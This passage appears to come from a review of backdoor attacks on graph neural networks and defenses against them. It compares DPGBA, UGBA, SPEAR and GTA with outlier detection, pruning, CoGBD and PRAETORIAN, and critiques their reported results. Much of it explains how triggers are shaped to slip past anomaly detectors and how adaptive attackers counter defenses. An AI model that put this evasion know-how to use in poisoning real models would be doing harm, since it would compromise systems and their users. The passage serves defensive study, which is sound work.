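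These rules apply to binary features, one at a time or in pairs. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, considers the whole feature vector. Three of UGBA's four authors also worked on this paper, and its attack was designed to fix a weakness in UGBA's triggers.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues first used principal component analysis to plot the features of trigger nodes and clean nodes on Pubmed in two dimensions. They found that the trigger nodes of GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean ones. They explain that a model learns an unusual trigger more easily, so a generator without a suitable constraint tends to produce outliers. They attribute UGBA's outliers to very large feature values, which its similarity constraint allows.

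They then used DOMINANT, a detector built on a graph autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Since it learns mainly from ordinary nodes, it reconstructs them better than unusual ones. DOMINANT gives each node a single error that covers both its features and its links. A very long feature vector tends to produce a large error even if its direction is normal. For example, if the reconstruction is off by a tenth of each vector's length, the error has length 0.5 for a node with features (3, 4) and 5 for a trigger node with features (40, 30).

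The defense, outlier detection (OD), trains DOMINANT on the poisoned graph and removes the 3% of nodes with the largest errors before the victim's model trains on the rest. At test time, it removes any node whose error is above the error cutoff from training. Trigger nodes make up less than 1.5% of the training graph in all four datasets, so the removed 3% could include all of them. On the clean graphs, OD changes accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

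OD lowered the success rates of GTA and UGBA to 0% on every dataset and against all three architectures. It had little effect on the random triggers of SBA, which were much weaker to begin with. On Cora, for instance, SBA-Gen's success rate was 45.3% without the defense and 44.1% with it.

Attack success rates of exactly zero are hard to explain by trigger removal alone, since a model usually assigns some test nodes to the target class even without a trigger. Zhang, Lin and colleagues may have counted every attack as a failure once the detector removed its trigger. If so, the zeros show that the detector found the triggers, but they can't be compared directly with success rates under other defenses.

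### How DPGBA makes its triggers typical

Like UGBA, DPGBA (distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack) uses a small network to generate up to three trigger nodes from the features of the node under attack. It chooses its poisoned nodes at random.

The attacker trains the generator against a second network, a detector f_d that estimates the probability that a node is real. The two have opposite goals for the same quantity:

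L_D = Σ log f_d(v) + Σ log(1 − f_d(g))

The first sum covers selected clean nodes v, and the second covers the generated triggers g. The detector is trained to raise L_D by giving clean nodes a high probability of being real and triggers a low one. The generator is trained to lower L_D by making triggers that the detector classifies as real. If the detector gives a trigger a 10% chance of being real, the trigger contributes log 0.9, about −0.11. If the generator raises this chance to 90%, the contribution falls to log 0.1, about −2.3. Generative adversarial networks had already used this method to produce realistic images.

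Real datasets contain outliers, and if the detector learned to accept them, the generator could imitate them and still produce outliers. The attacker therefore trains DOMINANT on the clean graph and leaves nodes with unusually large errors out of the clean nodes used to train the detector. The cutoff is one standard deviation above the mean error on Cora and only 0.01 standard deviations above it on the other graphs.

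### Keeping a typical trigger effective

Typical triggers are harder for the victim's model to learn, so DPGBA adds a two-part loss, L_E, on the surrogate model's representations of triggered nodes.

One part of the objective rewards a high cosine similarity between the representations of every pair of triggered nodes. The original nodes have different features, so the representations can become similar only if the triggers dominate them. The model can then associate a single pattern with the target class.

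The other part pulls each triggered node toward labeled nodes of the target class and away from the rest. For a triggered node i and a target-class node j, it adds

−log [s(i, j) / (s(i, j) + Σ s(i, k))]

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations and k runs over the labeled nodes of other classes. If s(i, j) is 0.8 and there are two other nodes with similarities of 0.1 each, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. With similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it is −log 0.2, or 1.61. (Cosine similarity can be negative, in which case the logarithm may not exist. Losses of this type usually apply an exponential first, and the printed formula may have left it out.)

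The main attack loss, L_T, also gives more weight to difficult nodes. Each node's cross-entropy loss is multiplied by exp(−p), where p is the surrogate's current probability for the target class. A node that the attack can't yet move has a weight near 1, and one that it already controls has a weight near 0.37. The generator minimizes

L_T + α L_D + β L_E

where α and β now set the weights of the two added terms. Before each update of the generator, the attacker updates the surrogate once and the detector 20 times. Comparing every pair of nodes would be slow on a large graph, so the attacker samples 4,096 unlabeled nodes per round. On OGB-arxiv, training takes 61 seconds, compared with 42 for UGBA.

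### DPGBA's results

The table gives attack success rates averaged over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT. The last two columns give clean accuracy without OD.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | DPGBA with OD | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 91.6% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 91.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
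| Flickr | 160 | 88.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 94.8% | 46.0% | 45.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 92.5% | 98.2% | 95.1% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

OD lowers DPGBA's attack success rate by less than three percentage points on every dataset. Without a defense, DPGBA does about as well as UGBA, except on OGB-arxiv, where it is three points behind. DPGBA's attack on OGB-arxiv is also larger than UGBA's original one. It poisons 565 nodes and adds up to 1,695 trigger nodes, or 1% of the graph.

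Plots of DOMINANT's errors on Flickr and OGB-arxiv show that the errors for trigger nodes are close to the average for clean nodes. This helps the triggers evade a detector that removes only the nodes with the largest errors. But clean nodes' errors vary, so a group of nodes whose errors are all close to the average could itself be suspicious.

The attacker used DOMINANT to select typical nodes, so a test with DOMINANT alone would favor the attack. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore tried five other detectors against a GCN. The largest drop in DPGBA's success rate was on Cora, from 97.7% to 94.3%, and the rate stayed above 90% in every case. This suggests that the triggers aren't tailored to a single detector. However, the paper reports no results for GTA or UGBA against the other five, so it is unclear how well those detectors find triggers in general.

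The ablations on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv support both main parts of the method. Without the adversarial term L_D, OD removed almost all the triggers. Without L_E, the attack was weaker both with and without the defense. In tests on Flickr without a defense, a higher α lowered the success rate and a higher β raised it. When OD is applied, Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend an α of at least 1 and a similar value for β. They did not separately test the selection of typical nodes or the extra weight on difficult ones, so the contribution of each is unknown.

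### Typical nodes can still be unusual neighbors

A trigger node can match the overall distribution of features and still differ from the node it is linked to. Suppose half of a graph's nodes are biology papers, with features near (1, 0), and half are physics papers, with features near (0, 1). A trigger node with features (0, 1) looks like a physics paper. If the attacker links it to a biology paper, the cosine similarity between the two nodes is near 0, and Prune can remove the link.

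An attacker has a reason to give trigger nodes the features of a typical member of the target class. Such nodes pass a check on their own features and also provide evidence for that class. DPGBA's second loss acts on the target's representation, and copying these features is one way to reduce it.

SBA-Samp copies its trigger features from random real nodes, so they follow the clean distribution. OD lowered its success rate on Cora only from 35.2% to 34.7%, but Prune stopped most of its attacks in Dai and colleagues' first test on OGB-arxiv.

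A detector that examines a node's links can catch some of these mismatches. DOMINANT reconstructs links as well as features, and DPGBA's detector is a GCN, which could combine a trigger node's features with its neighbors'. But neither detector requires the similarity between each pair of linked nodes to exceed a minimum.

When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested DPGBA against Prune, they added UGBA's similarity loss to it. DPGBA's success rate against a pruned GCN was then between 88.6% and 94.7% across the four datasets, slightly below UGBA's on each. They did not report results under Prune without the similarity loss, so the experiment doesn't show how much the distribution constraint helps on its own.

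It is also unclear whether one version of the trigger passes both checks. The same comparison lists DPGBA's results under OD, but these are identical to the main experiment's GCN results on all four datasets, so they probably come from the version without the similarity loss.

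## How the attacks fare against defenses

UGBA is designed to survive pruning and DPGBA to survive outlier detection, but an attacker doesn't know which defense the victim will use. Pan and colleagues tested UGBA, DPGBA, GTA and the feature-trigger attack SPEAR against eight defenses. They used two-layer GCNs, averaged results over five runs and kept to the attack budgets given earlier.

### Four attacks, eight defenses

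The table gives attack success rates on OGB-arxiv. CoGBD is Pan and colleagues' own defense.

| Defense | What it does | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.72% | 99.14% | 96.75% | 96.56% |
| Prune | Removes links between dissimilar nodes | 0.09% | 92.73% | 0.16% | 98.91% |
| OD | Cuts off nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs badly | 0.00% | 0.04% | 96.86% | 72.55% |
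| RIGBD | Looks for predictions that change when links are missing | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 96.61% |
| GNNGuard | Gives dissimilar neighbors less weight | 1.05% | 78.65% | 96.79% | 97.51% |
| RobustGCN | Gives neighbors with uncertain representations less weight | 86.86% | 94.93% | 96.58% | 95.99% |
| Randomized smoothing | Combines predictions from copies of the graph with half the links missing | 38.71% | 27.05% | 47.01% | 83.31% |
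| ABL | Isolates and unlearns the examples that the model learns fastest | 45.19% | 79.07% | 50.65% | 95.08% |
| CoGBD | Looks for nodes that don't fit their neighborhood | 0.00% | 2.88% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

UGBA survives Prune but not OD, and DPGBA survives OD but not Prune. Applying both defenses would probably stop both attacks on this graph, although Pan and colleagues did not test the combination. SPEAR does slightly better with Prune than without it, perhaps because a target that loses some neighbors relies more on its own features.

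The pattern is less consistent on the other graphs. Prune leaves DPGBA at 20.81% on Cora and 40.71% on Pubmed, but at 91.67% on Flickr. This is surprising because DPGBA's trigger nodes on Flickr are, on average, very unlike their neighbors. Perhaps the link to the target joins similar nodes and only the links within the trigger join dissimilar ones. Pan and colleagues don't report similarities for single links, so their results can't confirm this.

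In Pan and colleagues' tests, OD left GTA at 59.56% on Cora and 40.00% on Pubmed, whereas Zhang, Lin and colleagues had reported 0% on both. A likely cause is that Pan and colleagues poisoned four times as many nodes on these graphs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues' version of OD removes 3% of the nodes. On Cora, Pan and colleagues' 40 three-node triggers add 120 nodes to about 2,170 real ones, so with the same cutoff OD would remove 69 nodes, or at most 57% of the trigger nodes. On Pubmed, it would remove 488 nodes, only eight more than the number of trigger nodes, so more than eight false alarms would leave some trigger nodes in place. The cutoff doesn't explain everything, because OD lowered UGBA to 0.00% on Cora with the same number of trigger nodes.

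### Why missing links don't expose a feature trigger

RIGBD, the defense from *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, detects poisoned nodes rather than trigger nodes. It runs the backdoored model many times, removing random links each time, and flags the nodes whose predictions vary most. It then estimates the target class and trains the model to be less confident in that class for the flagged nodes.

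In the earlier worked example, class c led the target class by 0.8 until the attacker switched on the trigger node's features, which put the target class ahead by 0.16. Removing the trigger node's link puts c ahead again. An ordinary neighbor has about a third of the trigger node's weight, so removing its link usually changes the scores much less. The prediction therefore depends heavily on a single link, which is unusual for a clean node.

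A feature trigger does not depend on a link to an injected node. Dropping the target node's links gives more weight to its own features, which include the trigger, as ABARC's link cutting does. The model therefore still predicts the attacker's target class, just as it still predicts the true class of a confidently classified clean node.

Against RIGBD, the three trigger-node attacks had success rates of at most 13.21% across the four graphs. SPEAR's success rate was 62.28% on Cora and between 89.95% and 99.99% on the other three.

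The same difference appears under randomized smoothing. A trigger node with one link to the target stays attached in about half of the randomized copies of the graph. On Cora, the success rates of the three trigger-node attacks fell to between 49% and 53%, while SPEAR's was still 85.61%. The defense also lowered clean accuracy on Cora by five to eight percentage points.

### How CoGBD finds suspicious nodes

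CoGBD (consistency-guided graph backdoor defense) looks for nodes with low feature homophily. A feature trigger can cause low homophily as easily as a trigger node can.

The defender trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph. Its encoder is a two-layer GCN. One decoder reconstructs the node's features x as x̂, and another reconstructs the neighbors' aggregated features m as m̂. Each node's error is

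e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖m − m̂‖² + β ‖x − m̂‖²

The third term is closest to feature homophily. Suppose a node and its neighbors all have features (1, 0), and an attacker changes the node's features to (0, 1). Even if the autoencoder reconstructs both the new features and the neighborhood perfectly, the third term is 2β because the node no longer matches its neighbors.

(The printed formula for m adds up the neighbors' features, which would give well-connected nodes large errors even when they match their neighbors. The paper's analysis of computing costs mentions mean pooling, so the experiments probably used the average.)

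CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It treats flagged nodes without labels as possible trigger nodes and removes their links. Flagged nodes with labels may be poisoned, so the final model trains on

loss = Σ w(v) ℓ(v) − λ Σ w′(v) ℓ(v)

where ℓ(v) is the cross-entropy for v's given label. The first sum covers the labeled nodes and the second covers the suspects. The minus sign rewards the model for giving suspects a different class from their label, so it unlearns the link between trigger and target class.

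Many suspects are clean. On OGB-arxiv, 3% of the training graph is over 4,000 nodes, and SPEAR poisons only 565, so at least 86% of the flagged nodes are false alarms. The weights w and w′ are meant to limit the damage by making the treatment depend on the size of each node's error. Without them, clean accuracy under GTA falls from 65.08% to 60.51%. The printed formula for the suspicion score, on which both weights depend, is

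s = sigmoid(−(e − mean error) / (τ · standard deviation))

With τ = 0.5, a node two standard deviations above the mean would score 0.02, or 0.98 without the minus sign. Pan and colleagues say that high scores indicate suspicious nodes, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

### CoGBD's results

In the main experiment, the highest attack success rate with CoGBD in place was 7.27%, for SPEAR on Pubmed. With GAT or GraphSAGE as the final model, the maximum was 7.49%. When Pan and colleagues poisoned between 113 and 1,017 nodes on OGB-arxiv, success rates were at most 6.10%. However, flagging 10% of the nodes instead of 3% raised GTA's success rate to 24.37%, which they attribute to the extra false alarms. On unpoisoned graphs, CoGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.84 points.

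On Cora, all four attacks scored 0.00% against CoGBD. Like OD's zeros, these are hard to explain by trigger removal. Unless Pan and colleagues excluded nodes that truly belong to the target class, the zeros suggest that the model learned to avoid that class whenever the trigger is present. It would then misclassify triggered nodes that do belong to the target class. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the defended model classifies triggered nodes correctly, which would show whether this happens.

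The detection figures for Cora also don't fit the stated 3%, which would be about 69 nodes. Finding 80% of UGBA's 40 poisoned nodes and 71% of its 120 trigger nodes requires flagging at least 117. Either Pan and colleagues flagged more nodes on this graph, or they left some trigger nodes out of their count.

They also removed each term of the reconstruction error in turn on OGB-arxiv. The table gives the resulting attack success rates.

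| Term removed | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 2.88% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Node's own features, ‖x − x̂‖² | 0.00% | 55.66% | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Neighborhood, ‖m − m̂‖² | 0.06% | 42.74% | 78.46% | 0.72% |
| Node against neighborhood, ‖x − m̂‖² | 23.00% | 54.16% | 79.31% | 0.00% |

CoGBD needs all three of its terms to defend against UGBA, but it still works against SPEAR when any one of them is removed, including the homophily term. This weakens the claim that homophily is what exposes feature triggers.

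Choosing the weights α and β is another concern. Pan and colleagues chose each from nine values, and CoGBD needed a β above 2 to bring DPGBA's success rate close to zero. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can't measure the success rate, and the paper doesn't explain how to choose the weights without it.

### Does every effective attack lower feature homophily?

Pan and colleagues state a theorem that for any effective graph backdoor, poisoned nodes have lower feature homophily on average than clean ones. The proof measures homophily as the inner product of a node's features x(v) and the mean m(v) of its neighbors' features. It relies on four assumptions:

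- Clean nodes have an average homophily at least as high as the average for the whole graph.
- The shift that favors the target class goes against the poisoned nodes' neighborhoods, so [w(t) − w̄] · m(v) is negative on average.
- If the attacker changes features, the part of the change that doesn't help the attack doesn't raise homophily on average.
- If the attacker adds trigger nodes, the new neighbors lower the poisoned nodes' homophily by some margin on average.

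For trigger nodes, the last assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. The first is too, because if every node is either clean or poisoned, the clean average can be at or above the overall average only if the poisoned average is at or below it. The argument about the attack's effect shows only that poisoned nodes have lower homophily than before the attack. They might still be above the clean average if the attacker chose nodes with unusually high homophily.

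The assumption about feature changes fails if the attacker also wants to avoid detection. Suppose a document has the binary features (1, 0, 1, 0), and its neighbors' features average (1, 1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between the document and this average is 0.5, which is typical of this graph. The attacker changes the document to (1, 1, 0, 1). The fourth word is the trigger, and the other two edits only make the document more like its neighbors. The similarity rises to 0.82 and the inner product from 1 to 2.

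The attack can still work. If the document's own features have a weight of 0.20 and class c leads by 0.8 without the trigger word, the model only has to learn from poisoned training that the word favors the target class over c by more than 4. Poisoning many documents this way would give an effective backdoor whose poisoned nodes have higher homophily than the clean nodes. The theorem therefore doesn't hold for every effective attack, although the example doesn't show how easily a model would learn such a trigger on a real graph.

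The inequality holds for all four attacks on all four graphs, but the gaps vary widely. The earlier homophily table covered GTA and UGBA, and this one covers DPGBA and SPEAR.

| Attack | Nodes | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA | Clean | 0.1767 | 0.2647 | 0.3201 | 0.8346 |
| DPGBA | Poisoned | 0.1422 | 0.1777 | 0.2716 | 0.5251 |
| DPGBA | Trigger | 0.0691 | 0.0039 | −0.1033 | 0.0914 |
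| SPEAR | Clean | 0.1763 | 0.2642 | 0.3201 | 0.8143 |
| SPEAR | Poisoned | 0.1208 | 0.0887 | 0.3098 | 0.0852 |

SPEAR lowers the average by 90% on OGB-arxiv but by only 3% on Flickr. CoGBD still found all of SPEAR's poisoned nodes on Flickr and reduced the attack's success rate to 0.00%. The 3% drop is unlikely to have exposed these nodes. As in the test without the homophily term, something else in the reconstruction error must have exposed them, possibly the size of the feature changes.

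Some of the gap may also come from the choice of nodes. SPEAR poisons nodes that the model is uncertain about, and these may have had unusual neighborhoods before the attack. Pan and colleagues don't report the homophily of these nodes before the trigger was applied.

The low attack success rates against CoGBD also come from tests that did not include an attacker who adapts to it. UGBA comes closest, but its penalty covers only the trigger's links, so a poisoned node can still differ from its neighborhood as a whole. An adaptive attacker could give SPEAR's generator a reward for node-centered homophily, like the one in the harmonious objective for test-time attacks.

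### A dilemma for the attacker

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, put more emphasis on adaptive attackers. They argue that a trigger must have enough influence to outweigh the evidence from the target's real neighbors. An attacker can spread this influence over many trigger nodes, which then form a recognizable pattern, or concentrate it in a few, each of which has an unusually strong effect. Their defense, PRAETORIAN, looks for both these patterns and unusually influential nodes.

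To find patterns, it hides a node's features and uses an autoencoder to predict them from the surrounding graph. The internal-correlation score is 1 divided by the prediction error, so nodes that are easy to predict look suspicious. CoGBD instead flags nodes with large errors. The two ideas are compatible, because a trigger node can differ from ordinary nodes and still be easy to predict from the other trigger nodes around it.

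PRAETORIAN looks for strong individual nodes by hiding a node's features and measuring how much the predicted probabilities of its direct neighbors change, which gives the external-influence score. The defense combines the two scores, passes them along links to the labeled nodes and looks for a large gap in the ranking. It then removes the suspicious nodes from ordinary training and makes the model unlearn their association with the target class.

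Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN against SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the four usual graphs. It lowered the average attack success rate from 85.01% to 0.55%, while the other defenses left it between 35.05% and 62.33%. Clean accuracy averaged 68.83%, compared with 69.45% for models trained on clean graphs.

PRAETORIAN's ablations support using two scores. On OGB-arxiv, GTA kept a 95.99% success rate when PRAETORIAN used only internal correlation, and DPGBA kept 92.65% when it used only external influence. Each attack's success rate fell to almost zero with the other score.

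Another ablation removed the detected nodes and retrained the model without unlearning. The average attack success rate was still 66.07%, even though PRAETORIAN had found about 95% of the poisoned nodes and 91% of the trigger nodes. The poisoned nodes it missed may be part of the reason. But the result also suggests that many generated triggers work much like the neighboring backdoor, by providing evidence for the target class so strong that even a nearly clean model predicts it.

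### Testing the dilemma

Yang and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks. Two of them show the dilemma most clearly.

The first attack uses a single trigger node, which leaves no pattern within the trigger, and poisons only nodes that already belong to the target class. Hiding the trigger node then changes its neighbor's prediction less. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, a version based on DPGBA had a success rate of 53.74% without a defense and 18.09% with PRAETORIAN, the highest rate that remained under defense in these tests. The weak SBA attacks have about the same success rate on Cora under pruning, so the trigger may have had almost no effect left. Poisoning more nodes made the attack easier to detect, and with 40 nodes its success rate fell to 0.44%.

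The second attack adds random noise to the features of a larger trigger to disguise the pattern, and uses many poisoned nodes. On Cora and Pubmed, it needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or a very large trigger to reach an 80% success rate, and clean accuracy then fell by at least 10%.

The other three attacks also failed, with success rates of at most about 2% under PRAETORIAN. One optimized its triggers with full knowledge of the defense, one used weak triggers in training and strong ones at test time, and one used several target classes.

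These tests make the dilemma more convincing than a comparison with existing attacks alone would. Yang and colleagues also give a theorem that divides a trigger's influence into contributions from single nodes and from combinations of nodes. But a trigger's contributions can be large enough to change a prediction without standing out from those of ordinary nodes. Experiments are needed to show whether PRAETORIAN's scores can distinguish trigger nodes from ordinary ones.

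The argument also depends on the attacker adding trigger nodes, and SPEAR adds none. A feature trigger acts mainly through the target's own features, so it needs neither a pattern among several injected nodes nor a single injected node with unusual influence. PRAETORIAN might detect the trigger's effect on the target's neighbors, but Yang and colleagues did not test SPEAR, so their results don't show how well this would work.

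### UGBA against GNNGuard

Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with the test-time attacks TDGIA and AGIA on two datasets under three defenses. TDGIA links its nodes at weak points in the graph's structure, and AGIA uses gradients to choose both links and features. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Defense | TDGIA | AGIA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | Prune | 77.01% | 77.22% | 99.91% |
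| Flickr | RobustGCN | 78.61% | 78.61% | 99.23% |
| Flickr | GNNGuard | 55.68% | 56.01% | 99.91% |
| OGB-arxiv | Prune | 66.17% | 66.33% | 94.05% |
| OGB-arxiv | RobustGCN | 73.87% | 74.00% | 95.39% |
| OGB-arxiv | GNNGuard | 42.27% | 42.58% | 96.88% |

UGBA leads by at least 20 points in every row. Dai and colleagues don't say whether TDGIA and AGIA had to produce the target class or just any wrong class. If any wrong class counted, these two attacks are even weaker than their figures suggest. A clean GCN already misclassifies about 54% of Flickr nodes, so TDGIA's 55.68% there under GNNGuard would mean it had almost no effect.

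UGBA's 99.91% under GNNGuard on Flickr contradicts Pan and colleagues, who measured 0.00%. The experiments by Yang and colleagues provide a third measurement.

| Flickr | Dai and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned nodes | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Nodes per trigger | up to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UGBA, no defense | 96.9% | 98.83% | 99.96% |
| UGBA, Prune | 99.91% | 98.95% | 99.90% |
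| UGBA, GNNGuard | 99.91% | 0.00% | 97.83% |

The number of poisoned nodes can't explain the difference. Pan and colleagues poisoned twice as many as Dai and colleagues, which should have helped the attack, and Yang and colleagues poisoned the same number as they did.

The similarity of the triggers is a more likely cause. Dai and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 on Flickr, but the trigger nodes in Pan and colleagues' experiment had an average feature homophily of only 0.28. Such triggers might survive Prune but not GNNGuard if GNNGuard used a stricter cutoff. Neither paper gives its GNNGuard settings, so this is a guess. Two of the three groups found that UGBA survives, so the 0.00% is weak evidence that GNNGuard stops it on Flickr.

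GNNGuard does much better on the small graphs. Pan and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 28.41% for UGBA on Cora and 19.95% on Pubmed, and Yang and colleagues measured 13.16% and 8.26%. Results for RobustGCN are also consistent, with UGBA's success rate above 88% in every test by Dai and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues.

### Other conflicting results

The two 2026 papers disagree about other defenses as well, even on OGB-arxiv, where both poisoned 565 nodes and used three-node triggers.

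| Attack and defense on OGB-arxiv | Pan and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPGBA, Prune | 0.16% | 90.86% |
| DPGBA, RIGBD | 0.02% | 61.48% |
| GTA, RIGBD | 0.00% | 94.64% |

The gap for Prune may come from when it was applied. Yang and colleagues applied Prune and OD only during training, so the triggers stayed attached to the test nodes. If Pan and colleagues also pruned the test graph, they would have removed many of those triggers. Pruning at test time can make a large difference when triggers still work on a model trained without most of the poisoned nodes. A defender who can check new nodes before classifying them should therefore do so as well as clean the training data.

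RIGBD detects poisoned nodes in the training graph and changes how the model trains. Different settings for the missing links or the attacks could explain its results, but timing doesn't. Both groups agree that RIGBD stops UGBA on OGB-arxiv, but its near-perfect results against GTA and DPGBA need independent replication.
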